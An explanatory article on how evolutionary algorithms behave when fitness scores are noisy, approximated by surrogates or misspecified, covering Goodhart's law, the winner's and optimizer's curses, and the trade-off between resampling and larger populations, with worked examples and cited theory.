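# What evolutionary computation learned about optimizing against noisy or surrogate fitness

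## What does an evolutionary algorithm optimize, and how can its score be wrong?

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as wing designs or controller settings, scores each one, and breeds new candidates from those that score well. The idea dates from the 1950s. Lawrence Fogel and John Holland in the United States and Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Germany developed separate versions in the 1960s. Researchers came to treat these as variants of one technique only in the early 1990s (Eiben and Schoenauer, *Evolutionary Computing*).

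Engineers use evolutionary algorithms when they can measure how good a solution is but have no formula for improving it. The fitness function is the rule that assigns the score. Eiben and Schoenauer note that it is very often the only information the algorithm has about the problem, so nothing else in the method can correct an error in the score. Errors are common because measurements fluctuate, approximate models replace slow or expensive tests, and some scores reward the wrong thing. Researchers have studied the consequences for about five decades. Their results have a new use in some AI systems that run the same kind of search on candidates written by a language model.

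### The loop

Nearly every evolutionary algorithm fits in ten lines:

```
population = random candidates
repeat
    for each x in population
        score[x] = evaluate(x)
    parents = higher-scoring members of population
    children = copies of parents, some of them recombined
    change each child at random
    population = parents + children
until time runs out or the best score is high enough
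return the best-scoring candidate found
```

In a simple example, the candidates are eight-bit strings and the score is the number of ones. A random population might hold 01100010, 10110100, 00010000 and 11010110, which score 3, 4, 1 and 5. The algorithm keeps the two best, copies each, and flips one random bit in each copy. One flip might turn 11010110 into 11110110, which scores 6, and the other might turn 10110100 into 00110100, which scores 3. The mean score would then rise from 3.25 to 4.5 in one generation, even though one of the two flips lowered a score. Only the `evaluate` line depends on the problem. If it counted zeros instead, the same loop would produce strings of zeros just as readily.

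The three most important families differ mainly in what they evolve. Genetic algorithms, introduced by Holland, typically evolve strings of symbols and rely heavily on crossover, the exchange of segments between two parents. Evolution strategies, introduced by Rechenberg and Schwefel, evolve lists of real numbers, mutate them by adding normally distributed random steps, and keep a fixed number of the best. Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually of variable length. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the algorithm as running each program and comparing its behaviour with some ideal.

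In the notation of evolution strategies, a (μ+λ) strategy selects survivors from both the μ parents and their λ offspring, while a (μ,λ) strategy discards the parents and selects only from the offspring. When scores are noisy, a (μ+λ) strategy can keep a parent with one lucky score for many generations unless the algorithm evaluates it again.

Selection rules also differ in how much of the score they use. *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, lists the common ones. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and takes the best. Truncation selection keeps the top fraction of the population, and rank-based selection sets each candidate's chance of breeding by its rank. These three rules use only the order of the scores. Roulette-wheel selection, also called proportional selection, uses their values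 too, so a candidate with three times the score of another is three times as likely to be chosen.

### Taking the score apart

An evolutionary algorithm optimizes the measured score, and the experimenter wants true fitness. The gap between them has a part that stays the same when one repeats the measurement and a part that does not. For a candidate $x$ on its $t$-th measurement,

$$s_t(x) = f(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon_t(x).$$

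Here $f(x)$ is true fitness, $b(x)$ is a systematic error that depends on the candidate, and $\varepsilon_t(x)$ is random noise with mean zero.

A systematic error is harmless if it is the same for everyone. When the algorithm compares $x$ with $y$ it uses the difference

$$s(x) - s(y) = [f(x) - f(y)] + [b(x) - b(y)] + \text{noise},$$

and if $b$ equals some constant $c$ for all candidates, $c$ cancels. A scale that reads two kilograms heavy still puts parcels in the right order. There are two exceptions. A constant error can stop the search too early or too late if the stopping rule is "the best score is high enough". And it changes the selection pressure under the roulette wheel. Two candidates scoring 1 and 3 get 25% and 75% of the draws; add 100 to both scores and the shares become 49.5% and 50.5%, so that selection has almost ceased. Eiben and Schoenauer name the difficulty of scaling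 scores as the reason why tournament selection displaced the roulette wheel as the most widely used method.

The damage comes from errors that differ between candidates. Let $y$ be truly better than $x$ by an amount $d$, and let $\delta = b(x) - b(y)$ be the unfair advantage that the systematic error gives to $x$. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the algorithm averages $m$ independent measurements of each candidate, it picks the worse one with probability

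$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\delta - d)\sqrt{m}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $d = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and no systematic error, a single measurement picks the wrong candidate 36% of the time, and sixteen measurements bring that down to 8%. Now give $x$ an unfair advantage of 2. A single measurement goes wrong 64% of the time, and sixteen measurements go wrong 92% of the time. Averaging brings the algorithm closer to $f + b$. Where $b$ has reversed the order, more careful measurement makes the mistake more reliable.

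### Three errors with three different remedies

Noise is the part that averaging can reduce. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, a survey that organized the field's scattered work on imperfect scores, give the standard rule: averaging $m$ samples divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{m}$. (The rule needs noise with a finite variance. Cauchy noise, which produces occasional enormous outliers, does not satisfy it, though Jin and Branke report that experimenters saw no qualitative difference in how an evolution strategy performed under the two kinds.)

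*The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, another chapter of the Risi textbook, describes evolving a neural network that walks a simulated two-legged robot across randomly generated terrain. Some terrains are easy, so a weak walker can score well by luck and go on to breed. Completing a course earns about 300 points, and the task counts as solved when a walker averages more than 300 over 100 consecutive terrains. With one run per candidate, the best walker averaged only 220 to 230 in that final test. When the experimenters scored each candidate by its mean over 16 runs, the final walker passed 300. This took sixteen times as many runs per candidate and cut the noise to a quarter. Averaging still leaves some luck in the scores, so the best-scoring candidate tends to be worse than its score (the winner's curse).

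Averaging repeated evaluations does not reduce the error of a surrogate, a fast learned model that predicts the result of a slow evaluation. Surrogates are usually used to save computing time, and Jin and Branke mention aerodynamic simulations that take more than ten hours for a single calculation. A trained surrogate's error is deterministic, so it returns the same wrong number every time it evaluates the same wing. Running the real simulation on a chosen candidate corrects that prediction and supplies new training data for the model. The practical problem is therefore to decide which candidates to simulate. *Towards an Evolvable Cancer Treatment Simulator* (2018) contrasts this with the problem under noise, which is to decide how many times to sample a given candidate.

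Neither remedy fixes a misspecified score, one that rewards something other than what is wanted even when measured perfectly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the example of scientists. Nobody can write down a formula for being a good scientist, so institutions use substitutes such as the number of citations. Citation counts are partly random, since a paper may happen to catch attention, but a funder who selects researchers by citations can reduce this randomness by averaging over many papers. If the funder cannot wait for citations to accumulate and uses a model to predict them, real counts will correct the model's errors as they come in. The funder ends up with an excellent estimate of citations, but the gap between citations and good science is unchanged. Only evidence of another kind, such as experts reading the papers or other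 laboratories repeating the experiments, could reveal that gap.

In the formula, surrogate error and misspecification are both part of $b(x)$, and one can't tell them apart from the scores alone. They differ in whether there is a trustworthy evaluation one could run instead. Jin and Branke call the resource-intensive original evaluation the "true fitness function", which is natural for an engineer who trusts the simulator. The term can mislead, because this evaluation measures what the experimenter wants only if that trust is justified.

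### Where the standard classification stops

Jin and Branke sort the uncertainties that an evolutionary algorithm may face into four kinds. The first two, noise and the approximation error of a surrogate, make the score uncertain, and they matter most here. The third, robustness, concerns variation in the candidate. A factory will not cut a part to exactly the specified dimensions, so the design should still work when the dimensions are slightly off. The fourth, time-varying fitness, occurs when the problem changes, as when new jobs keep arriving and change which schedule is best.

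The classification omits misspecification because it takes the original fitness function as given. But ignoring either of the other two kinds can make the score misspecified. Suppose an engineer wants a part that tolerates manufacturing error but scores only the nominal design. Even if that score is free of noise and approximation error, it will favour a design that performs very well at one exact size and badly a millimetre away. A schedule scored on last month's orders has the same defect.

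### Selection makes a small error matter more

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal under ordinary conditions tracks it less well once someone uses the measure to select or steer. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

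We can't tell from the adage how bad things get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked this out for a simple model, $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal, and $\xi$ is a discrepancy that combines the systematic error and the noise from the decomposition above. They keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of candidates by $M$ and ask whether $M$ and $G$ are still correlated within that group. The answer depends on the tails of $\xi$, meaning how often very large errors occur.

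A correlation of 0.99 between the measure and the goal across all candidates would be superb in most fields. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, their rough rule is that such a measure remains useful until the selected fraction $\alpha$ falls to about $\exp(-1/2\varepsilon^2)$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. Here that is about one candidate in fifty billion. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, they suggest stopping near $\alpha \approx \varepsilon$, which is the top 14%. Beyond that point the correlation among the selected candidates can turn negative, so that higher scores tend to belong to worse candidates. An evolutionary run doesn't correspond exactly to one value of $\alpha$, since it creates new candidates as it goes. But keeping the best fifth for ten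 generations in a row is severe selection (one in ten million, if it were a single cut), so the heavy-tailed case is worth taking seriously.

The goal can still improve when the correlation vanishes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show this for a normal goal and a normal discrepancy, with more variance in the goal than in the discrepancy. The correlation among top candidates goes to zero, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising in proportion to the score, a case they call benign. They also drop the earlier model's least realistic assumption, that error and goal are independent. In one of their examples, a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, and the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Candidates that score well through a fault in the measure fit this pattern because they have a large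 $b(x)$ and little $f(x)$.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) draws a related distinction, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In "regressional" Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, and one can use ordinary Bayesian statistics to discount high scores accordingly. In "extremal" Goodhart, optimization pushes candidates outside the range where the correlation held, and the failure is hard to predict from data inside that range. Evolutionary algorithms are especially prone to the extremal kind because people run them to find candidates unlike the ones they already have.

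### Trouble with an exact score

An evolutionary algorithm can miss the best candidate even when $b$ and $\varepsilon$ are both zero. In the eight-bit example, the experimenter might want the string of eight zeros to score 9 and every other string to score its number of ones, as before. A score that does this is exact, but from almost any starting point, turning a zero into a one raises it. Selection therefore leads step by step to 11111111, which scores 8 and differs from the best string in every bit. This problem is called deception. The score ranks any two candidates correctly, but the algorithm can only select among candidates that its variation step has produced, and the ranking of those candidates leads it away from the best string.

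Bloat, the growth of evolved programs without a matching gain in fitness, can also occur even when the score has no error. The programs $x \cdot x$ and $x \cdot x + (y - y)$ return the same answer for every input, so a fitness function that compares behaviour with an ideal must rate them equally, which is correct if the experimenter cares only about behaviour. Such a score doesn't penalize length. Mutation and crossover constantly change the length of programs, and over many generations surplus code can come to make up most of a program.

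## How much of a measured gain survives selection on a noisy score?

The survey *Noisy Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms* (Rakshit, Konar and Das, 2016) describes how noise leads selection to discard some good candidates that measured badly and keep some poor ones that measured well. In the simplest model, a short calculation shows that the fraction of a measured gain that is real depends on how large the noise is compared with the true differences between candidates, not on how many candidates compete.

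### The normal model

Suppose a program produces $K$ candidates whose true fitness follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. It measures each candidate once, with independent normal noise of standard deviation $e$ and no systematic error, and keeps the one with the highest score. Independent variances add, so the scores have variance $s^2+e^2$. If we count the average candidate as zero, the winner's expected score is

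$$\text{measured advantage} = k(K)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2},$$

where $k(K)$ is the expected largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 3.24 for a thousand.

The winner's true fitness follows from what a score tells us about any candidate. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. The noise is independent of true fitness, so the covariance of score and true fitness is just $s^2$. A candidate with score $m$ therefore has expected true fitness $m \cdot s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. The program looked only at scores when it chose the winner, so the same line applies to the winner:

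$$\text{true advantage} = k(K)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\cdot\;\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

With $s=2$, $e=5$ and $K=16$, the winner scores about 9.5 above the average candidate but is truly only about 1.3 better. If the experimenter measures the same candidate again, the new noise averages zero, so its expected score drops to about 1.3 above average. The table shows the results for other numbers of candidates and for half the noise.

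| Candidates ($K$) | Noise ($e$) | Measured advantage | True advantage | Fraction that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 14% |
| 16 | 5 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 17.5 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 39% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 39% |

Halving the noise lowers the measured advantage but raises the true advantage, so an experimenter who compared the two by their reported gains would prefer the noisier set-up.

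These advantages are over the average candidate, which in an evolutionary run is usually a mutated copy that is worse than its parent. If mutation lowers true fitness by 2 points on average in the example with sixteen candidates, the winner's score is 7.5 points above the parent's true fitness, but the winner is actually 0.7 points worse than the parent.

One can estimate the real fraction from data. The standard deviation of repeated measurements of one candidate estimates $e$, and the standard deviation of scores across candidates estimates $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. When noise dominates, a small error in either number changes the result a lot. In the example, the scores have a standard deviation of 5.4, and if the noise were 5.3 instead of 5, the real fraction would be 3% instead of 14%.

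Jaśkowski and Kotłowski (2008), in *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments*, also assume that true fitness is normally distributed. They argue that this holds at least roughly in many domains, because mutation and crossover push the distribution of fitness in a population towards normal.

### Breeders, tournaments and disappointed decision makers

Animal and plant breeders use the same formula, called the breeder's equation, $R = h^2 S$. $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average on the measured trait, and $R$ is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic effects parents pass on. If a farmer breeds only from cattle 50 kilograms above the herd average and the heritability is 0.3, the calves should grow to about 15 kilograms above it. *Selection Response*, a textbook chapter that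 credits the definition of $R$ to Lush in 1940, also writes the equation as $R = i\,h^2\,\sigma_p$, where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the measured trait and $i$ is the selection intensity. Substituting $k(K)$ for $i$, $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ for $\sigma_p$ and $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ for $h^2$ gives the true advantage above.

The correspondence is exact only when the algorithm copies its candidates unchanged. A cow's weight depends partly on feed and partly on combinations of genes that break up when it reproduces, and heritability discounts for both. An exact copy of a candidate has the same true fitness as the original, so only the noise needs to be discounted.

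Miller and Goldberg (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, worked out how noise weakens tournament selection among $K$ candidates. They used order statistics, which describe how the largest, second largest and other ranked values in a sample are distributed, to predict how fast a genetic algorithm converges. When they tested it on maximizing the number of ones in a string, the prediction was accurate for a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

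Without noise, the normal model gives a true advantage of $k(K)\,s$. Noise multiplies this by $s/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, which is 0.37 in the running example. A tournament of sixteen then raises true fitness by 0.66 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for a noise-free tournament of two and 0.85 for one of three, so noise removes most of the selection pressure.

The loss also grows during a run, because the population becomes more alike while the noise stays the same. For example, suppose strings of 100 bits, each bit independently a one with the same probability, are scored by their number of ones plus noise of standard deviation 5. When half the bits are ones, the number of ones has variance 25 across strings, and 50% of a measured advantage is real. At 95% ones, the variance is 4.75 and the real fraction falls to 16%. At 99% ones, the real fraction is 4%.

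Decision analysts noticed the problem when they compared forecasts with results. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. This happens because picking the highest estimate tends to pick one with a positive error.

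Disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a set of its results that a faulty simulation had made too optimistic. When the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed. At two standard deviations, the choice is right 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21, so even a correct choice can have an inflated estimate.

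Their remedy is Bayesian: combine each estimate with what one knew about such options beforehand, and rank the options by the result. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski give the formula for the normal model. If a candidate has averaged $\bar m$ over $n$ measurements and the population mean is $\nu$, its adjusted score is

$$\frac{(e^2/s^2)\,\nu + n\,\bar m}{e^2/s^2 + n}.$$

The prior knowledge acts like $e^2/s^2$ extra measurements equal to the population mean, or 6.25 of them in the running example. If every candidate has the same number of measurements, the adjustment shrinks all the scores by the same factor and keeps their order, so it corrects the reported gain without improving the choice. With unequal numbers, it can change the choice. A candidate that scored 9 on its only run has an adjusted score of 1.2, while one that averaged 4 over sixteen runs has 2.9, so the second is the better choice.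 Jaśkowski and Kotłowski warn that an experimenter rarely knows $\nu$, $s$ and $e$.

### When harder selection stops helping

With normal noise, the true advantage keeps growing as $K$ grows, because the real fraction is constant and $k(K)$ has no upper limit, but the growth is slow. In the running example, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the true advantage from 2.4 to 3.6 and the measured advantage from 17.5 to 26. The winner improves, although its score now overstates its advantage by about 22 instead of about 15.

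*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how far the share of a measured gain that survives selection depends on the tail of the noise. The paper studies language models trained on a learned reward, but two of its theorems concern plain selection. They assume that the noise is independent of true fitness and that only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold $t$ are kept, as $t$ rises without limit.

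- If the tail of the noise falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and true fitness has no upper bound, then the expected true fitness of the survivors rises without limit.
- If the noise is heavy-tailed and true fitness has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true fitness of the survivors returns to the average of the unselected population. Selection at an extreme threshold then achieves nothing.

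"Heavy-tailed" here means subexponential, a class that includes the lognormal distribution and all power laws. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.

How much a high score favours a good candidate over an average one depends on the tail of the noise. To reach a score of $t$, a candidate with true fitness 2 needs noise of at least $t-2$, and a candidate with true fitness 0 needs at least $t$. Under normal noise with standard deviation 5, the better candidate is 2.4 times as likely to reach a score of 10 and 7.4 times as likely to reach 25. If the tail of the noise instead falls as $1/x^3$, its advantage nearly disappears as the threshold rises, and it is 1.95 times as likely to reach 10, 1.28 times as likely to reach 25 and only 1.06 times as likely to reach 100.

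Selection can do harm well before that limit. Suppose the noise in the running example is normal, except that a fault in the evaluator adds 100 points to one measurement in a thousand, at random. With sixteen candidates the fault rarely appears, and the expected true advantage is still 1.3. With a hundred candidates it is 1.7. With a thousand, the fault raises at least one candidate's score 63% of the time, a candidate it raised then wins whatever its quality, and the expected true advantage falls to 1.0. The damage is limited because every fault adds the same amount, so selection still works normally among the candidates that benefited. If the noise had a heavy tail instead, larger searches would keep finding larger errors, and the advantage would go to zero.

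If true fitness instead has a heavier tail than the noise, so that a few candidates are far better than the rest, an extreme score probably comes from one of them.

Thin-tailed noise gives no protection when the size of the noise depends on the candidate. Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which true fitness is standard normal. Candidates with true fitness between −1 and 1 have normal noise with variance 4, and the others have none. The score is unbiased for every candidate and the noise has a thin tail, yet the expected true fitness of the survivors goes to zero as the selection threshold rises. A score of 8 could come from an excellent candidate measured exactly, but such candidates are so rare that it almost certainly comes from a mediocre one with a lucky measurement. A population somewhat resembles this example if its mediocre members behave erratically and its best members behave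 consistently.

Dependence between errors and true quality may matter more in practice than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined an open reward model, a network trained to predict which texts people prefer, and found that its scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normal. If the errors were thin-tailed and independent of quality, stronger optimization should have been safe, but earlier experiments with small reward models had found that it eventually lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality.

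### Why evolution strategies stall near the optimum

Noise has little effect at the start of a run but eventually stops progress. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, ran two evolution strategies on the "sphere", a standard test problem in which the error is the squared distance from the optimum. The problem had ten parameters, each run had 10,000 evaluations, and the noise ranged from none to a standard deviation of 1. Early on, the strategies advanced at the same rate at every noise level. Each noisy run then slowed and stopped improving before it reached the optimum. Stronger noise made runs stall sooner and farther away.

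Hans-Georg Beyer had derived this residual distance in 2000. Kruisselbrink explains that candidates near the optimum are almost equally good while the noise is as large as ever, so selection degrades into random choice. The same shrinking differences between candidates weaken the tournament on bit strings.

The normal model gives the distance itself. Let the problem have $N$ parameters, and let the mutation steps have standard deviation $\tau$ in each. The strategy averages the best $\mu$ of its $\lambda$ offspring to form the next parent. Let $c$ be the expected mean of the $\mu$ largest of $\lambda$ standard normal draws, which is $k(\lambda)$ when $\mu=1$.

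1. At distance $R$ from the optimum, a step of size $\tau$ straight towards it improves fitness by about $2R\tau$. The offspring therefore differ in true fitness with a standard deviation of about $s = 2R\tau$.
2. By the normal model, selection improves true fitness by $c\,s^2/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. Close to the optimum $s$ is much smaller than $e$, and this is about $4cR^2\tau^2/e$.
3. Mutation also moves the offspring sideways in the other directions, which takes them away from the optimum. After averaging over $\mu$ parents, this costs about $N\tau^2/\mu$.
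4. Progress stops when the gain equals the cost, at

$$R^2 = \frac{eN}{4\mu c}.$$

The step size cancels, so a strategy cannot get closer to the optimum by taking smaller steps. Smaller steps reduce the damage from sideways movement, but they make the offspring harder to tell apart in the same proportion. Reducing the noise helps, but the distance shrinks only with the square root of $e$. Halving the distance requires cutting the noise to a quarter, which takes sixteen measurements of each candidate instead of one.

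Beyer and Arnold (2003), in *The Steady State Behavior of (µ/µI, λ)-ES on Ellipsoidal Fitness Models*, found that the same expression, $eN/4\mu c$, gives the final fitness error on stretched versions of the sphere, no matter how stretched they are. Their argument rests partly on analogy, so they checked it on three test functions with 30 and 100 parameters, averaging over 200,000 generations after the runs had settled. The results agreed well with the expression except when $\mu$ was almost as large as $\lambda$, because selection pressure is then so weak that the adaptive step size can grow without control.

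In the formula, the number of parents has a surprisingly large effect. With 30 parameters, noise of 1 and 60 offspring, a strategy that keeps only the top scorer stalls about 3.2 below the best possible fitness. One that averages the top 30 stalls about 0.3 below it, with the same number of evaluations per generation. Picking the highest score gives the largest expected gain in one round of the normal model, but near the optimum that score is mostly luck, and averaging many parents cancels much of the resulting random movement.

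The rule that adapts the step size can also fail under noise. Beyer and Arnold compared two such rules. One shrank the steps almost to zero before the strategy reached the predicted distance, which left a larger error.

A search can avoid stalling if the noise fades near the optimum. *Noisy Optimization* (2014) proves fast convergence with a fixed number of measurements per candidate if the noise variance falls quickly enough as the search approaches the optimum. Some real problems may meet this condition. For example, if the score is whether a controller succeeds on a random trial, and the best controller always succeeds, then its score does not vary.

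### A parent with a lucky score

The calculations so far measure every candidate afresh in each generation. *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* found that, surprisingly, the search performed better when surviving parents kept their old, lucky scores, even though children replaced the parent less often. This result is for a strategy with one parent and one child on the sphere with a very large number of parameters. When the parent's score is inflated, a child needs a higher score to replace it, which excludes many children that would have passed only through luck of their own.

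Researchers still only partly understand how such errors accumulate over many generations. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) studies a model that Esteban Real suggested from experience with machine learning. Each child's true fitness is its parent's plus a normal step with mean $-\delta$ and standard deviation 1, so mutation usually does harm. Each child's score is its true fitness plus normal noise, and the lowest-scoring individual is removed after each birth to keep the population size at $\mu$. In simulations, there is a best population size, which depends on both $\delta$ and the noise.

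Lengler and Ravi prove that, without noise, progress per child falls roughly as $(\log \mu)/\mu$ for populations of size $\mu$ up to $e^{\delta}$, and their experiments confirm that a single parent is best. A larger population uses evaluations on the offspring of inferior parents. With noise, a larger population can be worth those evaluations, probably because the search then doesn't depend on a single lucky score, but nobody has yet derived the best size.

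## Is it better to measure candidates again or to try more of them?

Each repeat measurement of a candidate could instead be used to try a new one. Explicit averaging means measuring each candidate $m$ times and averaging the results, which divides the spread of the noise by $\sqrt{m}$ but takes $m$ times as many measurements. Implicit averaging means measuring each candidate once and enlarging the population, so that errors cancel across many similar candidates.

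For a single round of selection, the answer follows from the normal model in the previous section. Suppose the candidates' true fitness has a standard deviation of 2, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the experimenter can make 64 measurements. Measuring 64 candidates once each gives a winner whose true fitness is about 1.7 above the average candidate's. Measuring 16 candidates four times each raises that advantage to 2.2, but measuring four candidates 16 times each lowers it to 1.7 again. If the noise is only 1, the best plan is to measure all 64 candidates once. Repeated measurement helps when the noise is large compared with the differences between candidates, and even then a few repeats are enough.

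Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, studied this trade-off for whole runs of a genetic algorithm. They showed analytically that less accurate evaluations make the search more efficient in some cases, and supported this with a case study on aligning digital images. Alignment suits the question because a program can compare two images at every pixel or, with much less computation, at a random sample of pixels. Researchers have since worked out much of the theory of when less accurate evaluations help.

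### How a population averages out noise

The clearest account of implicit averaging comes from Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*. They analysed Boltzmann selection, which gives a candidate with score $F$ a share of the offspring proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $\beta$ sets the selection pressure. Normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies every candidate's expected weight by the same factor, $e^{\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$. A common factor cancels when the algorithm turns weights into shares, so in an infinite population the noise has no effect at all. A finite population suffers because a few lucky members take too many of the places. When selection is weak, one can undo this by enlarging the population from $N_0$ to

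$$N = N_0\, e^{(\beta\sigma)^2}.$$

This formula also shows when to measure again. Averaging $m$ measurements of each candidate replaces $\sigma^2$ by $\sigma^2/m$, so each generation needs $m N_0 e^{(\beta\sigma)^2/m}$ measurements, which is lowest at $m = (\beta\sigma)^2$. If $\beta\sigma$ is below 1, measuring each candidate once in a slightly larger population takes the fewest measurements. If $\beta\sigma = 2$, measuring each candidate once requires a population 55 times as large as without noise, while measuring each one four times requires only about 11 times as many measurements in total.

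Rattray and Shapiro tested their theory on a simple neural network, scored on a fresh batch of examples at each evaluation. A smaller batch takes less computation but makes the score noisier, so the same reasoning gives the batch size that minimizes total computation.

For evolution strategies near an optimum, a larger population has an even greater advantage over repeated measurement. The formula for the final error on the sphere is $eN/4\mu c$, so measuring each candidate sixteen times cuts the error to a quarter. Using sixteen times as many parents and offspring takes the same number of measurements per generation and cuts the error to a sixteenth, as long as the formula applies.

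A larger population can also speed up a search that noise has almost stopped. Lengler and Ravi simulated their model with children that were on average 5 points worse than their parents. With noise of standard deviation 2, small populations improved several orders of magnitude more slowly than they did without noise. The gap closed quickly as the population grew, though noisier scores required larger populations to close it.

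### Counting ones with a noisy counter

Theorists usually study noise on two artificial problems over strings of $n$ bits. OneMax scores a string by its number of ones. LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. The string of all ones scores highest on both.

The standard algorithm, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps one parent string of $n$ bits. It copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability $1/n$, and replaces the parent if the copy scores at least as well. The theorems concern how the number of evaluations grows with $n$. Polynomial growth, such as $n^2$, is usually manageable, but exponential growth makes long strings infeasible to optimize.

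Liu, Fairbank and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem*, worked out how many times to measure each candidate on OneMax with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Their hill climber, a simpler version of the (1+1) algorithm, flips exactly one bit per step and measures parent and child $r$ times each. Its probability $p$ of choosing the better of the two, from the first section's formula for comparing two candidates, is 76% with one measurement each, 92% with four and 98.7% with ten.

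On ten-bit strings, repeated measurement increased the number of evaluations the climber needed, from about 206 with $r=1$ to 318 with $r=4$ and 612 with $r=10$. The best $r$ is higher for longer strings. With 1,000 bits, the climber failed to find the optimum within ten million evaluations when $r$ was 5 or less, even in a version that kept a running average of the parent's scores.

The reason is that mistakes undo earlier progress. If the climber runs for a long time, each bit is correct with probability $p$, so all $n$ are correct at once with probability $p^n$. For $r=1$ this is about 6% with ten bits, and the climber soon finds the optimum. With 1,000 bits it is about $10^{-119}$. To keep $p^n$ from vanishing, the error rate $1-p$ must be about $1/n$, which takes about 19 measurements for 1,000 bits. The number of measurements needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$. This fits an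 earlier result by Akimoto and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, that averaging away normal noise multiplies the running time by about $\log n$.

Papers appear to disagree about whether repeated measurement helps on noisy OneMax because they tested strings of different lengths. A paper by Qian and others found no benefit on ten-bit strings. The later *Bandit-Based Random Mutation Hill-Climbing* (2016) also found none at ten bits, but it found a clear benefit on strings of 50 to 1,000 bits.

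### When more measurements make things worse

Normal noise has mean zero, so averaging moves the score towards true fitness. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) proves that under other kinds of noise, taking more measurements can make the search slower. It analyzes the (1+1) algorithm on LeadingOnes with an evaluator that misreads one randomly chosen bit every time. The running time is exponential with one measurement per comparison, polynomial with about $n^4 \log n$ measurements of each string, and exponential again with $n^5$ or more.

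In a ten-bit example, misreading a bit can only lower the score of the best string, 1111111111, which averages 4.5. With 1111111110, there is a one-in-ten chance that the evaluator misreads the final zero as a one and returns a perfect 10, and that string averages 4.6. In general, the best string averages $1/n$ less than this neighbour. Measuring more often helps far from the optimum, where better strings have higher averages. At the last step the order is reversed, so very precise averages make the algorithm reject the optimum almost every time. Averaging a moderate number of measurements is accurate enough for the early steps but still noisy enough for the algorithm to accept the optimum by chance.

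This noise contains a systematic error, $b(x)$ in the notation of the first section, and is an extreme case. Sudholt (2018), in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, restricts most of the analysis to one-bit noise that occurs at most half the time, because with more frequent noise the evaluator usually doesn't score the optimum as an optimum. The theorem gives little reason to avoid repeated measurement in general, but it does show why it is worth checking that the average of an evaluator's scores ranks candidates correctly.

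Qian and colleagues also compared averaging repeated measurements against using larger populations on OneMax, drawing on both new and earlier proofs. Some of their noise models are artificial and were designed to show a difference between the methods.

| Noise on OneMax | Averaging repeated measurements | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator misreads one random bit | Polynomial | Polynomial |
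| Normal noise with large variance | Polynomial | Slower than any polynomial, if the number of parents grows with $n$ |
| Score is $f$ or $2n-f$, with equal chance | Exponential for any number of measurements | About $n\log^3 n$, with $3\log n$ parents |
| Score is $f$ or $-f$, with equal chance | Exponential for any number of measurements | About $n\log^2 n$, with $8\log n$ offspring |
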